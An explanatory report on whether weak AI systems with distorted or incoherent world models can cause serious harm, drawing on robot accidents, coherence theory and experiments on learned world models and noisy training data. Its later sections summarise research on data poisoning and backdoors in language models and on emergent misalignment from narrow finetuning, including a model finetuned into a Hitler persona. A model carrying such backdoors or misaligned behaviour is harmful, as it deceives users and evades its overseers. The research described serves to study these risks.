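# Whether low-capability AI systems with distorted or incoherent world models can cause serious harm

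## The question and what its words mean

The question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do serious harm when it performs far below human level and its picture of the world is wrong or contradicts itself. A system can end up with such a picture by learning from bad data. Much of the writing on AI risk is instead about highly capable systems.

A system's world model is the part of it that represents how things are and what follows from what. A programmer may have written it, as a set of rules or a map, or the system may have learned it from examples. The world model is distorted if it misrepresents the world, even if it is self-consistent, and incoherent if its answers or predictions cannot all be true. A route planner whose map still shows a demolished bridge has a distorted world model. A chatbot that gives the maximum safe dose of a drug as 5 milligrams in one answer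 and 50 in the next has an incoherent one.

It is fairly natural to argue that low-capability AI systems cannot do much damage, because large harms are usually hard to bring about. Breaking into a power company's network, for example, takes skills that an incapable system cannot supply. AI developers rely on this reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind guards against people who want to use its models for harm. The company tests whether a model has the capability to cause severe harm and adds safeguards only if it does. If the tests find no such capability, the company can make the inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it is unable to cause severe harm.

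Very simple machines have killed people. In January 1979 a robotic transfer vehicle at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot. Accounts differ on whether he had climbed into the storage racks because the system was giving wrong inventory readings or because it was retrieving parts too slowly. Injuries from industrial robots are not rare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing.

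A more recent Korean death shows how easily people attribute a mistaken belief to a machine. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong grabbed a worker who had come to check it and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Sarkar (2023), *South Korea robot crushes man to death*, ran under a headline saying the robot had confused him with a box of vegetables. But according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, the head of police investigations said the machine was not AI-powered and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer said that its sensors detected boxes and that the man had probably set it off by coming near with a box in his hands. Early evidence pointed to human error. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, still lists the death, which is a reason to be careful with counts drawn from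 such catalogues.

A machine with almost no world model can kill if it has enough force and a person is within reach, which is why factories put fences around robots. The open question is whether a weak AI system adds a danger of its own when people let it make or shape decisions and it acts on a false picture of the world.

### A few terms from machine learning

Most current AI systems contain a model whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small language model has a few billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has a similar definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". People don't enter facts into a learned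 model one at a time, so they can't simply find a false one and delete it.

Finetuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular job or style. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money, while a plain chatbot only returns text. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can act before anyone has a chance to notice a mistake.

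### Two readings of "low capability"

A low-capability system performs well below a competent human, either across tasks in general or at its assigned task. Systems often meet only one of these two definitions.

A narrow classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a few categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Its general capability is about as low as a system's can be, because it can do nothing else, though it may match a specialist at that one task. If a classifier that good misses a tumour, the cause may be a bad world model, but the classifier is "low capability" only in the general sense.

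A small open-weight language model, by contrast, can produce fluent text on almost any subject, so people can give it almost any task, including many it does poorly. It tends to be weak on both readings. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download. Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* points out that users can then run the model on their own machines and finetune it, so its last round of training data may be something the original developer never saw.

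An old system still in service fits neither description neatly. It may have been good enough when it was installed, then become less capable at its task because prices, roads or patients changed while its assumptions stayed the same. This can happen even if the system was never given bad data.

For accidents, the more important meaning of "low-capability" is "weak at the task". In this sense, even the most advanced model available is a low-capability system when somebody uses it for a job it does badly. Evidence from strong models can therefore bear on the question, but only where the model was weak at the task it was given.

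The size of the gap between the weak systems and the best ones in late 2026 depends on the measure used. The leading models in November 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) assessed such models on professional tasks in fields like chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. At the weaker end, the best open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored 15 in September on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and the second-best scored 11 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

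A table from the research institute Epoch AI, with data through August 2025, compares small and large models on the same tests. One of these is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Llama 3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, scored 26 percent, about what guessing would give. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 85 percent. But a model of roughly the same size as Meta's, which DeepSeek released in May 2025, scored 61 percent, so small models are not necessarily weak. Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months, perhaps somewhat longer in real use, since small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. This is one reason to measure low capability against a competent human rather than the frontier, which keeps moving.

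Weak systems stay in use mostly because they are cheap and fast. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. In an April comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 7 points on the Intelligence Index when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, but it produced 5.5 times less text. That can be a worthwhile trade-off for a service that handles many requests or has to respond immediately. A small model can also run on a local device without connecting to a data centre.

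There is some evidence that use is shifting toward frontier models instead. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, reports that weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for the company's frontier models between late April and late November, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. The shift is real, but these figures cover only one company's business customers, and figures of this kind don't include software already built into a hospital scheduler or a delivery robot.

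### Serious harm, and how it differs from catastrophe

The AI Act also has a usable definition of serious harm. Under point 49 of the European Commission's text, as it stood in May 2026, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
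- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission (2025) kept the same list in its draft guidance on such incidents.

"Indirectly" does a lot of work in that definition. It brings in the case where a system only gives advice and a nurse or a pilot acts on it. And the definition contains no threshold of capability: a crude system that leads to a death has caused a serious incident just as an advanced one would. (The Act treats "systemic risk" differently, and ties it to models at or above the level of the most advanced.)

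From here on, serious harm means roughly death, grave injury, large loss of property or livelihood, or disruption of an essential service. This definition differs from the Act's in two ways. A breach of rights counts when it causes a loss on that scale, such as the loss of someone's income or home, and a disruption can be serious without being irreversible. For example, some patients may not recover from the effects of a two-day outage of a hospital's systems, even though the systems are restored.

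A catastrophe is much larger than a serious incident and means millions of deaths or the breakdown of social order. The terms need to be kept apart because readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. That is much closer to catastrophe than to a serious incident, and a system could kill people without coming close to causing severe harm in their sense.

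### Accident, misuse and misaligned goals

AI can do harm because a person wants it to, because the system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, or because the system gets something wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described what was by then the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI by people, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents are harms from systems behaving in unintended ways. Their standard example of an accident, a self-driving car that crashes because the AI misunderstands its environment, is very close to the subject of this report.

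Their notion of accident is broad enough to include a system that understands its environment well but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. Their hypothetical example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout by overloading it. "Accident" in the narrow sense means a mistake of this kind. Someone may still be to blame for it, since somebody chose to put the agent in charge of the grid.

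Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme. They judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, works well when there is no adversary. This is a serious argument, but it concerns only harm that meets their very high bar for severity, and they say the height of this bar partly explains why human mistakes so rarely reach it. The argument also assumes that somebody does the testing. They list making AI systems more capable as one remedy for mistakes. If that is right, the inability argument has a limit, because the same lack of skill that makes a system useless to an attacker can make it dangerous to the people who rely on it.

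The boundaries between these categories are unclear in practice. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" so broadly that it covers a model whose training taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A model with many false beliefs might then count as misaligned rather than mistaken. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* divides causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, which leaves no obvious place for a system that is wrong about the facts. It also says that many real risks combine several causes or are hard to classify. The meaning of "misuse" varies too. In the AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside the intended purpose that could be expected of ordinary people, even without malice.

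In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded most of them by cause. The hard cases made up 21 percent of the coded risks. In these, they could not assign the cause to either humans or AI alone, because the source was unclear or described an interaction between the two. The figure is a share of risks described in the literature, not of real accidents.

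Zwetsloot and Dafoe also object that focusing on the last step before the harm hides the pressures behind it. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. In early 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking for fear it would make the car look bad beside its competitors. On that account, a better world model alone would not have saved her.

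### Three claims

The case for thinking that weak systems with bad world models are dangerous comes down to a chain of three claims:

1. Bad training data gives a system a bad world model.
2. A bad world model leads a system to harmful acts.
3. Low capability does not prevent the harm.

Each claim could fail separately. Claim 1 fails if training tends to average out the false items in the data, which may depend largely on whether those items err at random or all in the same direction. Even if Claim 1 holds, a system can get a bad world model in other ways, as the old system with outdated assumptions shows.

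Claim 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because a system can be wrong about many things that never affect what it does. It can also be so plainly wrong that its users quickly notice and switch it off, so a mildly distorted world model might be more dangerous than a severely distorted one.

The inability argument applies to Claim 3. A system that is bad at most things may also be bad at causing harm, or people may have the sense not to connect it to anything that matters. The deaths at Flat Rock and Goseong count against the first reply for machines that already have physical force, but they do not settle it for systems that can hurt people only through their own decisions or decisions people make on their advice.

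## How a world model can be wrong, and how it can be incoherent

The difference between an incoherent world model and a distorted one is easiest to see in probabilities. Suppose a forecasting system gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The system is incoherent because exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. We can tell this without knowing tomorrow's weather. Now suppose another system gives rain a probability of 0.95 and no rain a probability of 0.05 because its map puts a desert town on the wrong side of a mountain range. This system's world model is distorted, so its probabilities are badly wrong even though they add up to 1.

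A model's probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They are distorted to the extent that they differ from the true chances, and finding that difference requires checking the model against the world.

An incoherent world model is always wrong about something. If a chatbot gives two different maximum doses for the same drug, for example, at least one of them is wrong. But the error may be tiny, and a coherent model can be wrong about nearly everything, so how incoherent a model is provides only weak evidence of how distorted it is.

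### The betting argument

Coherence matters partly because incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the incoherent forecasting system treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets. It will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the system loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If its two probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the system for 90 cents and collected $1.

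Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Dutch Book theorem is that a Dutch book exists for any odds that break the basic rules of probability: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved roughly the converse, that no Dutch book exists for odds that obey these rules.

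The Dutch book argument against incoherent beliefs has well-known weaknesses. The system loses nothing unless somebody offers it the bets and it takes them, and most AI systems never bet on anything. A bookmaker could also reverse the bets and give the system a sure gain, which philosopher Alan Hájek has called a "Czech Book". *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) makes the more basic point that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences.

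An incoherent system can lose money even without a bookmaker. Suppose the same forecasting system manages a field. Drainage costs $60 and saves $100 of crops if it rains, and irrigation costs $45 and saves $100 if it stays dry. Because the system gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather a probability of 0.5, both look worth buying. Together they cost $105 and save $100 whatever the weather. If the costs had fallen outside a certain range, the incoherence would have made no difference.

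### Accurate but incoherent

A system's probabilities can also be inconsistent across time. Suppose a system puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7. It will read a barometer tonight and considers high and low pressure equally likely. It would raise its forecast to 0.8 after a low reading and lower it to 0.4 after a high one. These later forecasts average 0.6, so its present forecast of 0.7 is inconsistent with the forecast it should expect to make tonight.

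*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls models without this fault "coherent". It shows that the fault also allows a Dutch book, in which the bookmaker trades with the system before and after the reading. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the present forecast and the average later forecast give to any one event. Here D is 0.1. The bookmaker can guarantee taking up to D/(1 + D) of the system's money, or about 9 percent, even if the system must always be able to cover what it might owe.

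Reason and colleagues measured this kind of incoherence on eight real datasets. One version or another of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, had the lowest prediction error on seven of them. Yet on all five datasets that involved sorting items into categories, TabPFN's incoherence score was at least ten times that of a standard statistical approximation that was usually less accurate. Conversely, a system that updates by the exact rules of probability is always coherent, but its predictions can still be terrible if it starts from false assumptions about the world.

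Researchers have also tested whether incoherence leads to worse decisions. In one experiment, a simple model chose which data to collect next using one of two formulas, which always agree when a model is coherent. The model did worse than random selection with one formula and almost as well as an exact model with the other. In a separate test of eight approximate models, the two formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model.

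However, the loss from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was and had no correlation with how incoherent it was. Reason and colleagues therefore call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". Their experiments only cover choices about data collection, so it's unclear how far this applies to, say, a medical system. If it does apply, incoherence makes bad decisions possible and distortion largely determines how bad they are.

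### A street map that cannot exist

Probabilities are fairly easy to check for coherence because the model outputs them as numbers, but a neural network that has learned to navigate a city is harder to check because nobody can read its map directly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer the map from the sequences of moves that a network accepts as valid.

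Their method applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a taxi in Manhattan, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, and a sequence is a list of turns. A network has recovered the true world model if, after any valid sequence, it accepts all the valid continuations and no others. They test this in two ways:

- **Sequence compression:** when two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
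- **Sequence distinction:** when two sequences lead to different states, the network should pick up the continuations that are valid after one and not the other.

Checking whether each next step is legal can mislead, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

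The Manhattan experiment used networks of the type behind language models, trained on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Each network produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

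Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the networks' scores on the two tests, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that were valid at different detour rates.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
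| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The two networks trained on shortest routes became nearly useless once one turn in ten was a detour. They had given good directions only on routes similar to those in their training data.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a network with the right map could have produced these flaws through occasional slips, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The map they reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan. Yet the random-walk network handled most detours well, so an incoherent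 map doesn't always make a system fragile.

Large language models did poorly on the same tests when the "world" was a logic puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full seating order, but scored 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was Qwen 1.5 110B, which scored 0.53.

These tests require the complete rules of the true world, which exist for street grids and board games but not for hospitals. Because a network gives almost every continuation at least a tiny probability, the tester also has to choose a cutoff for what counts as accepting one. In Manhattan, the cutoff was 1 percent per step. The compression test mostly tests for incoherence, so a network with a consistent but outdated map, such as one that still showed a demolished bridge, could pass it.

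### Forcing illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid a cutoff by looking only at the move a network makes. They call a network sound if it replies with a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. One illegal move is enough to prove that a network is not sound, but failing to find one proves very little because there are far too many possible games to check.

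Researchers trained 24 small networks on chess games and set several programs to play against them. The most effective program chose whichever legal move led the network to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the networks was sound, even those trained on the largest datasets, which made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games.

One of these chess networks had learned from 16 million human games. The opposing program forced it into an illegal move in about 39 percent of games that began with openings from the training data. With random openings, the figure rose to 67 percent after 20 moves and 86 percent after 60. Even when the network in effect played itself, with a program correcting White's illegal moves, it made an illegal move as Black in 29 percent of games. An error rate that looks negligible per move can add up over a long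 game.

An illegal move is evidence that a network's model of the rules is distorted. It isn't evidence of incoherence on its own, since a network could consistently follow slightly different rules. But Balogh and Jelasity also found that many networks suddenly became very unreliable after move 150, the longest game length in the training data. The rules of chess don't change at move 150, so a network that treats the same position differently before and after that point is incoherent.

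### Defining a concept and then using it

Most topics people ask language models about lack rules as exact as those of chess. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models could use concepts that they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included the sunk cost fallacy. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

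The seven models in the main test defined concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write an example that met given conditions, or to edit one. When it only had to judge whether something was an example, it was wrong about 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A model could fail like this because it consistently misunderstands the concept. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. To distinguish this from incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether it was an example. They scored how often the two answers conflicted, where 0 means never and 1 means as often as with random guessing.

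The average over nine models was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, meaning that each model's two answers conflicted about three times in ten. At the other end, o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but got 52 percent of the editing tasks wrong, which looks more like distortion than incoherence.

There are some reasons for caution about these numbers. All of the models predate GPT-5, so the results may not hold for current systems. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people would do on the same tasks, and relied on examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. A model can also get a low incoherence score by producing only easy examples. And models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which may account for some of the conflicts. (This is related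 to error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from variation between runs and not from a steady bias.)

### Do these systems have a world model at all?

People may disagree about whether many of these systems have a world model that could be distorted or incoherent, partly because they mean different things by the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", with uses that range from video generators to learned simulators.

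*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) tries to define "world model" precisely. It points out that a program could correctly predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Under the paper's definition, a network uses a world model if a simple function can extract a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity, and the network's output depends on that state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition also requires that the network computed the state and that the state couldn't simply be read from the input.

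A network can behave well and contain the right information and still fail this standard. Balogh and Jelasity could extract the board position from their chess networks with a simple function. In the networks trained on the largest datasets, when one of their attacks produced an illegal move, that move was also illegal in the extracted position at least 80 percent of the time. In those cases the network contained a more accurate picture of the board than the one that determined its move. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the extracted positions had no causal role in most of their networks, although earlier work on the board game Othello had found a causal role for such positions.

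I think the dispute over whether a system has a world model matters less for harm than it first appears to, because a lookup table with a wrong entry can send a vehicle the wrong way just as a false map can. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the more radical view that the significance of any world model depends entirely on human interpretation. Even if that's right, people do interpret the outputs and act on them. Whether a system has a world model matters more for predicting what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, which Li and colleagues suggest is often the crucial question in these debates.

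The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, with no internal picture. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions. They also prove that no such reconstruction is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption.

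The result guarantees little about weak agents. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a given outcome, n the largest number of steps in the goals an agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. The error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as a perfect one on goals of 101 steps, the error in the estimated probability of an even-chance outcome is at most about 0.07. If it can only manage goals of two steps, the bound is about 0.75, which is no constraint, since an estimate of a 0.5 probability can't be off by more than 0.5. So a low-capability agent might have an accurate world model, a distorted one or none.

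Richens and colleagues also note that an imperfect agent, even one that achieves most of its goals, may never have had to learn about very improbable outcomes. Its world model could omit a rarely used route or a rare brake failure without much effect on its average performance.

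## What disordered training data does to a model

Claim 1 was that bad training data gives a system a bad world model. Good data doesn't guarantee a good one, though. The taxi networks that Vafa and colleagues tested had trained only on valid routes but still had impossible maps of Manhattan. The effect of wrong data depends heavily on the kind of error. A network can usually learn the right answers even if one label in three is wrong at random, but if those wrong labels all follow the same mistaken rule, it is likely to learn that rule as well.

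### Label noise in image classifiers

Neural networks can learn from data whose labels are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label has a one in ten chance of being right, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. Their best network still classified 91 percent of the test images correctly.

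A network can learn from data with many random wrong labels because most of their effects cancel out. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of examples, and the wrong labels push them in different directions, while the correct labels give a small but steady push in the right one. More noise does mean the network needs more data. With 10 random labels per clean one, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

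Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that leaned toward particular wrong answers. The networks stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers errors spread evenly over K categories. It proves that, given unlimited data, certain networks can learn the best possible classifier as long as the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits that threshold is 90 percent, and about 89 percent of the labels were wrong in the noisiest dataset from the 2017 experiments.

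A classifier only has to pick the most likely category, so this tolerance of wrong labels doesn't show that training favours truth. If the wrong labels are spread over nine categories, the right one can be the most common even with a small share of the labels. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would therefore rank that category first.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

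In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether language models do more than reproduce the frequencies in their training data. The paper is a single-author preprint and its models are small by commercial standards, but the design is unusually clean.

The main training set contained 5,000 mathematical problems, including multi-step arithmetic and equation solving. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

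Earlier studies usually asked whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. That comparison is biased when errors vary. Suppose a model has seen the right answer half the time and ten different wrong answers 5 percent of the time each. If it simply copies these frequencies, the right answer beats any single wrong answer by 50 to 5. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced:

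share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that copies its training data scores exactly 50 percent, however many forms the errors take. The table gives the scores for four model sizes and the proportion of test problems the models solved when they wrote out the most probable answer.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, consistent errors | Solved, random errors | Solved, consistent errors |
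| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

With random errors, only the largest of these models gave the right answers more than their share of the probability. Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they favoured falsehood. In a related test, after training on only correct solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64 percent and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7 percent. On a second dataset, in which the right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, models with at least 12 million parameters preferred the correct solutions, and the preference reached 59.4 percent at 86 million. The preference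 for truth therefore seems real but modest, and the model size at which it begins is uncertain.

The preference for right solutions persisted when most of the solutions in the training data were wrong. With four randomly wrong solutions for each right one, a model that matched the proportions in its training data would have been right 20 percent of the time. The 86-million-parameter model was right 36 percent of the time.

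When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct ones. The scores were between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, slightly below 50 because the false solutions were shorter on average and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. The range was 46.7 to 49.3 percent among solutions of equal length. Krestnikov also found no filtering of falsehoods in ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". When a false rule was more common than the truth, the model preferred the false answer. The smallest model did so in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions were false, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent were false.

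### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment suggests that the effect of false answers in training data depends on whether a model can predict the error. Each false answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn which false answer to expect. Krestnikov compared these with false answers picked at random, using models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer's share fell from about 55% with random false answers to about 43% with predictable ones.

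When the choice of false answer depended on a more complicated calculation, which the models failed to learn, the share stayed 3 to 6 points above 50 percent. An error that follows a rule can therefore affect a model like a random error if the rule is too hard for it to learn. This might give very weak systems some protection against elaborate falsehoods, but not against simple ones.

Even where the figure dropped below 50, the right answer remained more probable than the specific false answer the rule selected, by about 65 to 35 in one of the models. The rest of the lost probability went to other wrong answers, so the models may only have been less sure of their arithmetic. The main result also has an unexplained exception. When one false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, the model still favored the right answer, at 55.6 percent with 86 million parameters.

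In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws two experiments as evidence for the original explanation that models favour true answers because a compact set of rules can generate them. In both experiments, the apparent preference for truth came from comparing the right answer with only one of many possible wrong ones. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that the effect exists at every size and that consistent errors do better than chance. The contrast between random and consistent errors remains after these corrections. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

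The way a system chooses its answers may matter more for harm than this small preference. The models trained with random errors solved more problems at every size, even where their share was well below 50 percent. Random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so the single most probable answer is often right. A system that samples its answers by probability loses much of this benefit and will sometimes produce one of the errors.

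When errors in the training data are consistent, their effect depends on how much of the data contains them. If half the data follows a false rule, the model assigns about equal probability to two incompatible answers. This makes it incoherent, because it can contradict itself from one run to the next. As the false rule's share of the data grows, the model's answers become more consistent but less accurate. The result is a distorted model, whose errors are harder to catch by asking the same question twice.

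Larger networks seem to handle random errors better. In an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues with 100 random labels for every clean one, a very simple network reached only about 40 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for the best network. A weak system is therefore probably worse than a strong one at ignoring scattered errors, and no better at resisting simple, consistent ones.

### Planted data

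Rolnick and colleagues assumed that nobody had chosen the errors to do damage. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, often to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

A few planted documents can affect a model even when its training set is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number needed to create a backdoor hardly changes between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and that as few as 250 were enough. In a summary with the same title, Davies and Gal (2025) point out that the largest model had trained on over 20 times more data than the smallest, so the planted documents made up a far smaller share of its data.

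This fits the pattern of consistent errors, because the planted documents all agree and ordinary text is unlikely to contain many examples of the trigger that could counteract them. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that the experiments covered only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The results don't establish that 250 documents could give a model a false belief about something like drug doses.

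A backdoor can leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. If the trigger changes the model's answer to an unrelated question, the model is incoherent, but tests without the trigger won't reveal this.

### Narrow finetuning

Finetuning a finished model on a small dataset of one kind of example can also do damage. Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to answer coding requests with insecure code. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, the model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions on subjects far from programming, such as power and harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike a model that a user has jailbroken into ignoring its safeguards, a model finetuned this way may still refuse a directly harmful request.

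Other researchers reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open-weight models, which include small models, and a rank-1 adapter, a very simple adjustment to a model's parameters, could produce it. The damage is broad but uneven across topics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before finetuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the effect on a given topic depends partly on what the model had already learned.

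Training data can make a model misaligned even when no single example is harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported on a model known as "Wolf". *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes its training answers as individually innocuous, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After finetuning, the model identified itself as Hitler and gave extreme answers in tests of misalignment. Someone checking the examples one at a time could easily have approved all of them.

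### Do finetuned models have one wrong view or several?

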